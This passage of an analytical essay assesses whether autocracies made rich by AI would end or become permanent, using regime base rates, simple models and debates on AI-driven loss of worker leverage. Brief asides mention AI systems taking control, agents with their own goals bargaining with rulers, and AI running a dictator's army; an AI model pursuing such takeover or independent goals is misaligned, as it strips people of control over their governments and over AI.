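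Neither result establishes that inequality causes erosion, because unequal countries differ from equal ones in many other ways, including how much their citizens trust each other and their governments. Bermeo plausibly argues that the social relations Lipset thought supported democracy may change as industry shrinks and wealth becomes more concentrated, even if GDP per head keeps rising. If a country doubled its average income and a small group received nearly all the gain, Treisman's model would predict a safer democracy, while Rau and Stokes's results would lead us to expect more erosion.

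### Breaking down and declining

By a rough count, high-income democracies have accumulated more than 1,000 country-years since 1990, and only one, Hungary's, has broken down on V-Dem's classification. That is a rate of about 0.1% a year, or about a 10% chance of breakdown over a century. The true rate could be as high as 0.5% a year, which would raise the chance over a century to nearly 40%. Even at that rate, rich democracies would be far safer than the poor democracies of the Cold War, which often lasted less than twenty years.

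But many of those years come from Sweden and Switzerland, whereas the discounting argument depends on what happens to rich democracies that were recently autocracies. The closest match is the seventeen former autocracies that joined the high-income group in 1990 or later. Together they have spent only about 300 years as rich democracies. Hungary's is the one breakdown among them, so the rate is about 0.3% a year, or a 28% chance of breakdown over a century. With so little data, the true rate could be five times as high.

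Decline is far more common than breakdown. Eight of the 46 high-income democracies at the end of 2025 are on Nord and colleagues' list of countries becoming more autocratic, but only one has broken down. Much of that difference comes from how democratic these countries were before they declined. Suppose a score of 0.50 separates democracy from autocracy. A country that starts at 0.90 can lose 0.30 and still be a democracy, while the same loss would end a democracy that starts at 0.60. Old, rich democracies usually start high, so they can survive a bad government or two. A country that had just emerged from autocracy would probably start closer to the line, however rich it was.

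Those eight declines may still end in recovery, as Poland's seems to be doing, but wealth might not help these countries much. In the study that Bermeo cites, Boese and colleagues found that richer democracies were less likely to start backsliding, but once backsliding had begun, they were no more likely than poorer ones to survive it.

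## The case for giving autocracy less weight in AI governance

No published work seems to make the discounting argument from start to finish. Different people defend different parts of it, and some of them would reject the conclusion. The version below is therefore a reconstruction, in the strongest form the evidence allows:

1. Rich countries without oil wealth have not stayed autocratic for long.
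2. Advanced AI would make countries much richer, autocracies included.
3. An autocracy in the age of AI would therefore probably last decades, a small part of a long future.
4. People who care about the long-run future should therefore concentrate on risks that nobody can undo, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI systems.

### Who holds which part

The main source on how long rich autocracies last is Treisman's work on the delayed effect of income. According to Good Authority's account of that work, the effect should eventually appear because leaders always change if you wait long enough. Nathan Barnard's count in *China-AI forecasts*, which finds only two exceptions among 53 rich places, also helps the argument, although Barnard uses it mainly to argue that autocracies have trouble getting rich.

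The claim about growth has more support. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours thinks AI that helps or replaces researchers could make economies grow much faster. Forethought, a research group, suggests that growth might keep speeding up after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly any work a person can. A leading country that tried hard enough could then produce more than 99% of the world's output.

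An example shows how that could happen. Suppose a country's output doubles in ten years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, while a second country follows the same path five years behind. After 17.5 years, the leader's output is 8 times its starting level and the follower's is 2.8 times. Less than two years later, the leader's is 32 times and the follower's is 3.7 times.

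AI might not enrich all countries equally. If a democracy led in AI, autocracies might still get rich, only more slowly. But a leading autocracy, unlike Spain and Taiwan under autocracy, wouldn't need the markets or protection of richer democracies. Income per head could also rise much less than total output. Goldstein and Salib point out that average consumption may not be astronomically higher than today's if the population keeps growing.

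Goldstein and Salib come closest to arguing that an AI-era autocracy would be temporary. They think permanent lock-in would require a single institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which no institution has ever had. But their advice is nearly the opposite of giving autocracy less weight. They think elections, separated powers and individual rights prevent such an institution from emerging, so protecting these may be the best way to avoid lock-in. Their optimism also applies mostly to AI that emerges in liberal democracies.

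80,000 Hours ranks "stable totalitarianism", a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or forever, somewhat below its most pressing problems. Its argument, which does not rely on wealth, is that a totalitarian regime would have to emerge, come to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, and that this combination is unlikely.

The forum post *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* (2026) discusses whether people who think a superintelligence would probably escape human control should want China to lead. The argument is that China's ruling party might be quicker to stop a dangerous system because it is so worried about losing power. This makes sense only if autocracy is less bad than losing control of a superintelligence, which depends heavily on how long the autocracy is expected to last.

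*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* accepts part of the same reasoning. It argues that the Chinese Communist Party's present repression, though tragic, would count for little beside the lives of trillions of future beings. But the post still favours an American lead, on the grounds that the party probably wouldn't democratise if it controlled the future and that its rule would miss out on most of the possible value. Someone who heavily discounts today's harms can therefore still give autocracy a lot of weight if they expect it to last.

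### People with plenty

People who already have plenty gain less from seizing more, which also supports the argument. Przeworski (2005) formalised this idea in *Democracy as an equilibrium*. In his model, rich democracies can also redistribute more income than poor ones without putting democracy at risk, which would be useful if AI put many people out of work.

In the earlier example, satisfaction was −1/*c* (with *c* in thousands of dollars), and the risk of death or prison lowered it by 0.1. For someone with an AI-era income of $200,000, doubling that income would add only 0.0025, and seizing the entire world economy would add less than 0.005, because satisfaction on this formula never rises above zero. Nobody with those preferences and that income would risk prison for any amount of money.

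The argument depends mostly on that ceiling. If satisfaction followed the logarithm of income, it would have no ceiling, and becoming a million times richer would add about 20 times as much satisfaction as becoming twice as rich. Goldstein and Salib also discuss agents who value each extra unit of resources as much as the last. Somebody who wants to settle as many planets as possible, or to convert everyone to one religion, may never feel they have enough, and people who seek power often want it for its own sake.

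SSRC's *Anxieties of Democracy and Distribution* calls explanations of why democracy survives in rich countries "mainly speculative". It also says that both rich and poor people have reasons to keep an existing democracy. Those reasons help rich democracies survive, but they do much less to get an autocrat to leave, since even a very rich autocrat may fear prison after leaving office.

### How much of the time autocracy would take up

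The earlier formula for the long-run share of democracies comes from a two-state model, which can also put numbers on this argument. Let *a* be the yearly breakdown rate, *b* the yearly democratisation rate and *x* the share of time under autocracy. In the long run, moves in the two directions must balance:

*a*(1 − *x*) = *bx*, so *x* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

With *a* at 0.2% and *b* at 5%, *x* is 0.2/5.2, or about 4%. These rates are illustrative, but they are close to those Przeworski and Limongi found for democracies and autocracies with incomes above $5,000.

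An appendix shows that the long-run share of autocracies doesn't depend on where a country starts. A country that is certainly an autocracy today has a 37% chance of being one in 20 years, 11% in 50 years and just over 4% in 100 years, by which time its starting regime hardly matters. If this discounting argument is right, losing the struggle over who controls AI would be a disaster for a generation or two, and after that the world would look much as it would have anyway.

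The result is quite sensitive to the rates, however.

| Breakdown rate *a* | Democratisation rate *b* | Average length of an autocracy | Long-run share of time under autocracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 20 years | 2% |
| 0.2% | 5% | 20 years | 4% |
| 0.3% | 3.6% | 28 years | 8% |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 250 years | 56% |

The third row uses the earlier estimates for newly rich democracies and for rich autocracies without oil, counting Hungary as an autocracy that ended. The last row combines the pessimistic end of the range for all high-income democracies with the pessimistic end for those autocracies. This combination is unlikely, but there are too few historical cases to rule it out.

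The first two rows also show that some work on autocracy is still valuable even if the argument is correct. Preventing one particular autocracy gains about 20 years of democracy, while halving the breakdown rate halves the time spent under autocracy for as long as the lower rate lasts. So the argument reduces the importance of the outcome of a single struggle for power much more than the importance of stronger courts or safer elections.

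The model leaves out two things that would make autocracy last longer. The first is partial democracy, the third category that Epstein and colleagues used. If an autocracy took 20 years on average to become a partial democracy, and a partial democracy took another 20 to become a full one, the full transition would take 40 years on average, even without setbacks.

Autocracies also differ in how likely they are to fall. Suppose half of them fall at 10% a year and half at 1%. If they all fell at the average starting rate of 5.5%, about 6% would survive for 50 years. With the two different rates, about 30% would, nearly all of them from the durable half, and the average autocracy would last 55 years instead of 18. A regime that used AI to secure itself would presumably belong to the durable half.

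### A small chance that it never ends

The extreme case is an autocracy whose chance of ending is zero. Suppose a new autocracy lasts 20 years on average if it is temporary. It then fills 2% of the next thousand years. Now add a 10% chance that it never ends. The expected share becomes

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%

The permanent case accounts for 10 of those 11.8 percentage points, or about 85%. The 10% figure is also just an illustration, so the table includes other values and a longer time horizon.

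| Chance that the autocracy never ends | Expected share of 1,000 years | Part due to permanence | Expected share of 100,000 years | Part due to permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 5% | 0.12% | 83% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 34% | 1.02% | 98% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 85% | 10.02% | 99.8% |

Over a thousand years, the risk of permanent autocracy becomes the larger part of the problem once its probability exceeds about 2%, and over 100,000 years the threshold falls to about 0.02%. A longer future makes temporary autocracies matter less but permanent ones matter more, so anyone who discounts autocracy because the future is long needs to be extremely confident that permanent autocracy is impossible.

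Published guesses put the probability of lasting totalitarianism fairly low. 80,000 Hours uses what it calls a highly simplified calculation to estimate that the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century is below 1%. It also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand.

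Both guesses give the chance that such a regime emerges and lasts, while the table starts from an autocracy that already exists. If the chance of an autocracy emerging were one in five, an overall risk of 1% would mean a 5% chance that it became permanent once it had emerged. The expected share of a thousand years spent under autocracy would then be 6.9%, with nearly three quarters of that coming from the case in which the autocracy is permanent. Both guesses are also about totalitarian rule, which is a narrower category than autocracy.

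The historical record can't tell us whether some rich autocracies would be permanent. Two of the three without oil have ended, if we count Hungary and leave out Hong Kong. But even if 10% of such regimes were permanent, there would still be an 81% chance that two chosen at random would both end. The much longer record of poorer autocracies is more reassuring because none has proved permanent, but those regimes didn't have advanced AI.

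Even a small risk of permanent autocracy adds up if it keeps recurring. *How confident are you that it's preferable for America to* points out that a 99% success rate in each period gives a more than 99% chance of failure within 459 periods. In the two-state model, with *a* at 0.2% and *b* at 5%, a new autocracy begins about every 520 years. If each had a 10% chance of becoming permanent, the chance that at least one had done so would pass 50% after seven autocracies, or roughly 3,500 years. The long-run share of time under autocracy would then approach 100% instead of 4%. This assumes that the risk stays constant and that democracy can't become permanent too. If the risk halved with each new autocracy, the total chance of a permanent one would stay below 20%.

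Permanence also changes the comparison with extinction. Suppose a year under autocracy is worth half as much as a year under democracy. A 20-year autocracy then reduces the value of the next thousand years by 1%, the same expected loss as from a one-percentage-point risk of immediate extinction. If the autocracy has a 10% chance of being permanent, the expected loss rises to 5.9%. The last step of the argument is to concentrate on risks of irreversible harm, which include permanent autocracy. The argument can justify giving less weight to autocracies that would end anyway, but we would need a way to tell in advance which ones those are.

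### What the argument assumes about wealth

Even for temporary autocracies, the argument depends on rising income making an existing autocracy more likely to democratise. Przeworski and Limongi tried to separate this effect from that of having been rich to begin with. In their data, autocracies were more fragile in countries that were already richer when first observed, but later growth had less consistent effects. Each extra $1,000 per head (in 1985 dollars) raised the yearly chance of democratisation by about 1.1 percentage points in countries that were independent by 1950, but lowered it by 1.9 points in countries that became independent later.

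The second estimate is based on very few democratisations, so it is not good evidence that growth protects autocrats in newer states. But AI would make countries richer through growth, and the evidence for the argument is weakest in this comparison.

The effect must also hold at incomes that no large country has ever had. The richest autocracy in Przeworski and Limongi's data was Singapore in 1990, at $11,698 (about $24,000 in 2011 dollars), followed by East Germany at $10,433. AI might raise incomes to several hundred thousand dollars.

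Statistical models give no reliable guidance at very high incomes. Treisman's 20-year estimate for competitive elections is a straight line in log income, so each tenfold rise in income adds 69 percentage points to an autocracy's chance of democratising. Going from $10,000 to $1 million would add 138 points, which is impossible. Przeworski and Limongi's model includes the square of income, so its curve can bend. It predicts a 5% yearly chance of democratisation at incomes between $5,001 and $6,000, but only 1.7% above $7,000. If we extend that curve to $20,000, the chance is practically zero. These opposite predictions for very rich autocracies come from the shapes of curve the researchers chose.

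Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) questions whether we can extrapolate at all from the link between wealth and democracy, which it calls "culturally and historically bound". It argues that there is no reason why some future autocracies couldn't be as rich as Sweden or Germany. Singapore already is, so the open question is whether a large autocracy could become that rich too.

Very fast growth raises a further problem, because the delay that Treisman found lasts years and depends on rulers leaving. An economy growing at 3% a year becomes 1.8 times as large in 20 years. At 20% a year, it becomes 38 times as large. If its population stayed the same, an autocracy growing that fast could go from $20,000 per head to more than $750,000 under a single ruler. Nothing like this has happened, so we don't know whether people there would demand democracy sooner than Spaniards did under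 Franco, or be so satisfied with their ruler that they wouldn't demand it.

Finally, the argument holds only if the causes that linked income to democracy in the past keep working. Przeworski and Limongi note that we can use one period to predict another only if a given income implies the same chances of regime change in both. Advanced AI could break that condition by making workers and soldiers unnecessary. MacAskill (2025), in *How to make the future better*, warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once this happens. In the two-state model, *a* would rise and *b* would fall. If *a* rose to 2% a year and *b* fell to 1%, countries would spend two thirds of the time under autocracy, however rich they were.

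## Whether wealth made by AI would support democracy

The discounting argument depends on the assumption that wealth from AI would affect politics much as wealth from factories and offices did. But oil has made several countries rich without making them democratic, and several writers think AI would work more like oil than like industry. If they are right, we can't use Spain and Taiwan to estimate how long a rich autocracy would last once machines did most of the work.

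### Two hundred years against five thousand

Garfinkel (2021) argued in *Is democracy a fad?* that democracy will probably recede over the next several centuries. His first reason is that democracy is so new. States have existed for about five thousand years, and for most of that time nearly all of them were dictatorships. A few small states, most famously in Greece, came close to being proper democracies for a couple of centuries, but such states tended to lose their democratic features as they grew or came under the influence of larger neighbours. Democracy became common only in the past two hundred years, with a major reversal in the middle.

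Two centuries isn't long for a social trend. Greek democracy lasted about that long, and so did the European craze for witch-hunting, which took off in the early sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. Some trends last much longer. Egyptians mummified their dead for about three thousand years, and Christianity has lasted nearly two thousand.

A commenter on the post objected that these examples show only that long trends can reverse, not that they "often" do, as Garfinkel had written. A few examples are compatible with only 5% of a very large number of trends reversing. Finding the real rate would require listing trends that had already lasted two centuries and counting how many continued much longer. Another commenter suggested Peter Turchin's Seshat database of world history as one of the closest things to such a list.

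Without that count, we could use a rough rule based only on something's age. If we assume we are looking at a trend at a random moment in its life, and it has lasted *T* years so far, the chance that it will last at least *t* more is *T* / (*T* + *t*). Taking democracy's age as 200 years, the rule gives it a 17% chance (200/1,200) of lasting another thousand. But because the rule depends only on age, it gives almost the same answer for vaccination, which is slightly over two hundred years old, and few people would expect vaccination to disappear on that basis.

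The choice of comparison matters too. One commenter cited the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who thinks people lived in egalitarian bands and made decisions together until about twelve thousand years ago. On that view, autocracy is the exception in human history. Someone replied by citing newer research suggesting that many prehistoric groups were far less equal. We could also count only industrial states, which have existed for about as long as modern democracy has. So the historical record alone can't settle much, and Garfinkel's prediction depends heavily on his second argument, about causes.

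### Why elites might stop sharing power

That argument starts from Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites accept democracy when resisting it would be worse for them. Garfinkel thinks industrialisation made democracy more acceptable to elites. They had less to fear from voters once their wealth was in factories rather than land, and they benefited from tax-funded schools because they needed skilled workers. Revolt also became a greater threat to them, partly because unrest in one place could now stop production in many others.

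Full automation would reverse most of this. Strikes and draft resistance would achieve nothing if machines did the work and the fighting, and machines might also put down protests. Elites would also have more to lose from elections. Most people might live on welfare payments while a minority lived on investments, and it would be hard to argue that the rich had earned their money by working. Voters might then demand far more redistribution, and elites would get nothing back from it, because educated and healthy citizens would no longer make the economy more productive. Garfinkel describes the present as a valley between industrialisation and automation where conditions happen to suit democracy.

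He gave an 80% chance that the share of people living in democracies in a thousand years would be substantially lower than today, assuming at least a million people still exist then and largely govern themselves. He later lowered this to 65%, partly because of the comments, and called the new figure "mostly made-up".

Garfinkel also saw two ways that automation could help democracy. Elites in a much richer world might mind redistribution less, and machines that reliably count votes and enforce laws could protect elections from interference. But he noted that the same technology could protect a dictatorship's institutions.

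Treisman attributes most democratisations to rulers' mistakes rather than deliberate power-sharing. Automation wouldn't stop rulers from making mistakes, but many of those mistakes led to democracy only because protesters, soldiers or officials could then force the ruler out, and automation would weaken all three groups. So there is reason to worry that automation would make democratisation less likely, even if Acemoglu and Robinson are wrong about why elites usually give way.

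### From lost wages to lost leverage

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare revenue from AI with revenue from oil. They start with why governments look after people at all. People pay taxes, and they can also threaten a ruler's hold on power, either by voting or by revolting. AI would remove the first reason in several steps:

1. AI systems do most jobs more cheaply than people, so companies stop hiring and wages collapse.
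2. The government loses most of its income tax and lives on taxes from the companies that make or use AI.
3. Spending on schools no longer pays for itself, because educated citizens don't earn or produce more than uneducated ones.
4. People without wages have less money to support themselves or a political movement, and they can't put pressure on anybody by refusing to work.
5. The government can ignore them at little cost unless they still have votes that count or could plausibly revolt.

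Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues drew the same comparison in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) and added that ordinary people's losses of influence over the economy, culture and the state would reinforce each other. Companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence policy and public opinion, which helps them grow richer still. Ordinary people could lose their influence without a coup. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, contrasts them with older accounts in which AI systems seize control quickly.

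*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that states would lose their incentive to serve citizens whose work had no value, but doubts that everybody would lose power. The people running governments and leading AI companies would probably keep theirs unless the AI systems had goals of their own. Whether they did matters a lot for the risk of human extinction but less for democracy, which would end in either case.

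Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in two ways. An oil state still needs people to staff its army and civil service, but AI and robots could do those jobs too. And a ruler who expects the oil to run out has a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do, but AI won't run out.

They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. These figures also show a weakness in the comparison, because Norway and Congo depend on natural resources to about the same extent but are very different politically.

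Oman and Equatorial Guinea are an even closer match. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that some autocrats face a credible threat of revolt and spend their oil money on welfare to prevent it. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people in the age of AI, because a ruler with better surveillance and weapons would have less to fear and could withdraw the welfare later.

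*Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use before governments lose interest in their citizens, claims that most people in Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. Oman's health record makes that hard to believe. A state funded by oil can treat its people well, and presumably one funded by AI could too. But Oman is still an autocracy. If AI made a ruler rich enough to give every family a comfortable income, the country could be a pleasant place to live without ever holding the free elections that the discounting argument requires.

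In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes an outcome he considers unlikely but possible. Income tax revenue would collapse just as millions of people needed welfare, so the government would have to "strike a deal" with AI companies to tax them more heavily. In return, the companies would gain power over government spending. The problem would be worse outside the United States, because American AI companies could record their profits in tax havens.

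In Carvalho's most extreme case, the rich stop trading with everybody else. A family that owns a car factory currently sells cars, spends the profits on food and services, and pays several kinds of tax. It could instead convert the factory to make robots that farm its land and clean its house. The family would live as well as before without selling anything, so there would be no sales or wages to tax. Carvalho compares this with feudalism, in which even a powerful lord needed peasants, a clerk and a blacksmith. GDP could fall dramatically. The discounting argument would then fail at its first step, because the country wouldn't be rich on the measure that researchers have linked to democracy.

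### Labour's share of income so far

If AI were already making workers less important, we might see it in labour's share of income, the part of the value of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. This share can fall even while wages rise. Suppose a country's output is worth 100 and its workers receive 60. If output later rises to 1,000 and workers receive 100, their share drops from 60% to 10%. A general strike would then probably do much less damage, although a few essential workers can sometimes stop far more production than their pay would suggest.

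In the United States, labour's share of business output was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to official figures quoted in Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. (The article mistakenly calls this a share of GDP.) It had been 63.9% in early 2000. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that the share in the third quarter was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, a fall of a little under one percentage point.

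The recent decline is about twice as fast as the average of roughly 0.4 points a year since 2000. Output is also growing with hardly any extra work. In the third quarter, output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% while hours worked grew by 0.1%, according to a first estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

None of this shows that AI is the cause. Much of the decline happened before today's AI systems existed. An economist interviewed by Fortune (2026) blamed automation, which includes much more than AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the decline mostly predate AI. He attributes them to a decade of automation, investment, and slower hiring by companies that overhired after the pandemic, according to Shopifreaks' *Workers’ share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026).

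Some of the fall in labor's share of income is also due to accounting. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* describes research by the economists Zidar and Zwick, who attribute about a third of the fall to business owners who report their pay as profit to save tax. Many of these owners work in professional services, finance and health care. This third of the fall doesn't reflect a loss of bargaining power, because a clinic, for example, still can't treat patients without doctors, however they report their pay.

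This offers little reassurance, however, because labour's share could stay fairly high until AI systems could do nearly all jobs and then fall quickly. When machines take over only some tasks, demand for people to do the others often rises, which is one reason wages have grown since the Industrial Revolution.

### Whether voters could tax the owners

Goldstein and Salib doubt that human work would become worthless. Suppose an AI system earns $500 an hour designing drugs and could also drive a van. Using it as a driver would cost its owner $500 an hour in lost earnings, so the owner would do better to hire a person at any lower wage. People could therefore earn high wages even if AI were better at every job. But this requires AI systems to be scarce. If the owner could rent another one for $2 an hour, a human driver could charge no more than $2 for the same work.

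Even if wages did collapse, they argue, voters in a democracy would elect governments that taxed AI and shared out the money. People would then still be the economy's main customers, so companies would continue to make what people wanted.

They also think the comparison with oil states misreads the economist Hazem Beblawi, who helped develop the theory of the rentier state. Beblawi's theory applies only to states that live mainly on money from abroad, such as payments for exported oil, and in which few citizens help earn it. He wrote that an internal rent, "even substantial, is not sufficient". A Gulf state also owns its oil, so it doesn't need to tax anybody. A government that taxed privately owned AI would need the owners to pay, and they could threaten to shut down production, much as workers can threaten to strike.

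This is a fair point about Beblawi, but it may not apply to AI. A government that raises its income at home normally depends on its people because they produce that income. If machines produced nearly everything, a government could raise money at home and still need very few people. Some income from AI would also come from abroad. A Gulf monarchy that owned data centres and sold computing power to foreign companies would fit Beblawi's description almost exactly.

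The government would also depend on the AI companies' owners, who aren't necessarily the public. Suppose AI companies paid 80% of a country's taxes and a thousand families owned them. Those families could withhold most of the government's revenue, while everybody else could withhold at most 20%. Goldstein and Salib answer that redistribution would spread ownership, because people could buy shares with money from the state. It would be wise to encourage this, but shares are a poor substitute for work as a source of power. Nurses can deprive a hospital of their work by staying at home, whereas an angry shareholder can usually only sell to somebody else, and the data centre keeps running. A government can also confiscate shares, which it can't do with a nurse's training.

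Goldstein and Salib's best argument rests on voting power rather than economic leverage. In a democracy, a leader has to please enough voters to win. If one company owned all the AI, a majority could vote to expropriate it, and only a handful of people would lose. The more concentrated the ownership, the easier this would be politically. They accept that expropriation would slow growth, but they think a democracy could keep doing it indefinitely.

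Voting to expropriate an AI company could well work if the election stayed fair, but the company might try to prevent that, and it would have a great deal of money to spend on lobbying and persuasion. Carvalho adds that AI companies could cut off organisations they disliked once everyone depended on their products. Voters would also have to decide what to do with an expropriated company. They could divide the shares among themselves, which would make ownership broad. If the state kept the company, the government would own its main source of revenue, as the Gulf monarchies do, and the next leader would depend less on taxpayers.

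Redistribution would have to come quickly as well. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* points out that unemployment in Germany was just over 30% in 1933, when Hitler took power. In the early 2010s, people in Portugal, Greece and Spain lost trust in their political institutions as unemployment rose. All three countries stayed democratic, and they were much richer than Germany was in 1933, so mass unemployment need not destroy a rich democracy. But in those crises most people still had jobs, and the unemployed could reasonably hope to find work eventually.

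### What Norway can tell us

People who think democracies can handle this kind of wealth often cite Norway. It was already a rich and stable democracy when it found oil, with an efficient civil service and little corruption. Its national investment fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. Goldstein and Salib note that the government has remained responsive to its citizens, and Drago and Laine agree that Norway escaped the resource curse through good government.

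Norway isn't the only evidence. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Timing seems to matter a great deal, because a country that has working elections before the money arrives can use them to control whoever receives it.

Still, Norway has never faced the situation that worries Garfinkel. About 70% of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians teach, build, nurse and pay income tax. If they all stopped work, the country would be in serious trouble within days. We know from Norway that a democracy can survive a huge windfall while its people remain productive, but no country has yet had a population whose work nobody needs.

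Elections alone might be enough to protect people whose work is no longer needed. Democratic governments treat pensioners well because they vote, even though they do little paid work. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves and who could strike if a government cancelled elections. It is much less clear who would defend elections if nobody's work mattered.

### Countries that are already autocracies

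The discounting argument depends on rich autocracies becoming democracies, and Goldstein and Salib give little reason to expect that. Voters in a liberal society can demand redistribution and threaten to expropriate AI companies, but people in China or Saudi Arabia can't do either. The timing that favours Norway counts against these countries, because the wealth from AI would arrive before elections. Drago and Laine expect autocracies with AI that can replace workers to succumb to the intelligence curse, and they think democracy is probably necessary to avoid it.

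Part of the reply might still apply, because an autocrat who relied on private AI companies would need their owners to cooperate, and the owners might ask for something in return. But they would probably ask for low taxes and secure property, which a ruler can grant without letting anyone else vote. The ruler could also nationalise the companies, or punish one owner to frighten the rest. Goldstein and Salib also suggest that AI agents with goals of their own might make demands on a ruler who used them to suppress revolt. If so, the ruler would have to bargain with the agents, but that wouldn't give citizens a say.

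There are better reasons for hope. People might have more schooling and more free time, and both could make them want democracy even if they had less power to insist on it. A ruling party with enormous wealth to share out might also expect to win free elections, as Taiwan's did in 1996, and so be willing to hold them.

The order of events matters too if Treisman is right that development usually brings democracy only after a change of ruler. If AI made an autocracy rich and the ruler died while most people still had jobs, the country might democratize as Spain did. If AI replaced most workers before the succession, the new ruler would face people who were richer than Spaniards were in 1975 but far less able to disrupt the economy.

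The two-state model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose Goldstein and Salib are right that democracies would continue to break down at only 0.2% a year, but autocracies fall at 0.66% a year instead of 5%. Przeworski and Limongi observed the 0.66% rate in the poorest countries, and it stands in here for a world in which wealth no longer puts any pressure on rulers. The long-run share of time under autocracy would rise from 4% to 23%, even if AI gave rulers no new way to hold on to power.

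## Whether AI could make an autocracy permanent, or a brief one decisive

AI would probably give rulers new ways to hold on to power. Autocracies have ended because the ruler died, the army or the ruling party changed sides, crowds filled the streets, the ruler made a bad mistake, or a foreign enemy won a war. To make an autocracy permanent, AI would have to keep all five from ever ending it.

That is a lot to ask. Suppose each of the five has a 1% chance of ending a regime in any given year, which adds up to about 5%. (The numbers are invented, but the total is close to the rate at which autocracies with incomes above $5,000 fell in Przeworski and Limongi's data.)

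| What AI does | Yearly chance that the regime ends | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 14 years |
| Removes one of the five dangers | 4% | 17 years |
| Removes four of them | 1% | 69 years |
| Makes all five 90% less likely | 0.5% | 138 years |
| Makes all five 99% less likely | 0.05% | About 1,400 years |

Even a regime that had removed four of the five dangers would more likely than not fall within a century. AI could therefore make an autocracy last much longer but still leave it far from permanent.

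But the dangers are connected. Protesters usually bring down a ruler by persuading soldiers to stop obeying, and a ruler's death matters because the elite then has to agree on a successor. If AI made the elite unnecessary, it would weaken several of them at once. Also, one autocrat often replaces another, so democracy would arrive more slowly than the table implies.

### What AI changes about each ending

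Treisman found that income affects democratisation mainly after a change of ruler, so anything that postpones the succession probably postpones democracy too. AI may speed up medical research and so help dictators live longer. Someone who took power at 50 and lived to 110 could rule for sixty years. 80,000 Hours also raises the possibility that a dictator could leave control of the army and the surveillance system to an AI that would pursue the same goals forever.

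The dictator would have to trust that AI a great deal. A system that could run the country after the dictator's death could probably run it before then too. The dictator's relatives and generals would also have every reason to change its instructions once the dictator died. Many rulers might prefer an ordinary heir with obedient machines, which would still make the succession safer because the heir would need fewer allies.

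AI could make the most difference to the support of the elite. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company Anthropic, argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove this dependence. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd because they have friends or relatives in it, but machines would not have this reason to refuse.

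A ruler who needs fewer people to stay in power may also be easier to overthrow. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup because other forces stood aside, and that with AI a small group might not need human help. An autocrat who relied on AI systems would have to worry about whoever maintained them. A ruler can survive a few defections among a thousand officers because each decides separately, but a thousand copies of one AI system would probably all obey or all refuse. Some rulers may avoid relying on AI for that reason. Still, a coup by the people who run the systems would most likely produce another autocrat.

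AI could also help rulers avoid mistakes, which Treisman thinks contributed to more than two thirds of democratisations. A good forecasting system might have predicted that Argentina would lose the Falklands War. But Leopoldo Galtieri would have had to believe the forecast, and dictators are often surrounded by people who tell them what they want to hear. An AI adviser trained on censored news and falsified local statistics could repeat the same errors with more confidence. Surveillance might not solve this problem, because people who know the state is listening are more careful about what they say.

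Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a quiet autocracy is secure. *Scaling laws of political regime dynamics* notes that political scientists still lack a general theory of why some autocracies are stable for decades and then collapse suddenly, as communist rule in Eastern Europe did in 1989. Forty calm years under AI surveillance would therefore be weaker evidence of permanence than they might seem.

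An autocracy that led the world in AI might have little to fear from foreign armies, while one that fell behind could be more vulnerable to defeat than it is today. The change may be smaller for Russia, China and North Korea, because their nuclear weapons already make invading them extremely dangerous. Losing a war abroad could still bring down their rulers, as defeat in the Falklands brought down Galtieri even though no one invaded Argentina.

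That leaves protest, where AI can help both sides. NED's *AI for Civil Society* (2024) reports that Kenyans protesting a tax bill in 2024 built one AI tool to explain the bill and another to share information about corrupt politicians. They could do this because they had access to foreign AI services and a fairly open internet. People in the most repressive countries have neither, and *Autocrats' Digital Advances Underscore the Need for Civil Society* (Kerley, 2025) warns that China's methods of digital control are spreading abroad.

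The advantage might also shift over time. An opinion article in the Oman Observer predicts that AI will at first make tightly closed societies more fragile, but could later strengthen autocracies as fewer people control the best models. If so, AI's early effects on autocracies would be a poor guide to its later ones.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most detailed evidence on protest comes from *AI-tocracy*, in which Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial-recognition AI helps the Chinese police prevent unrest. They used news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies.

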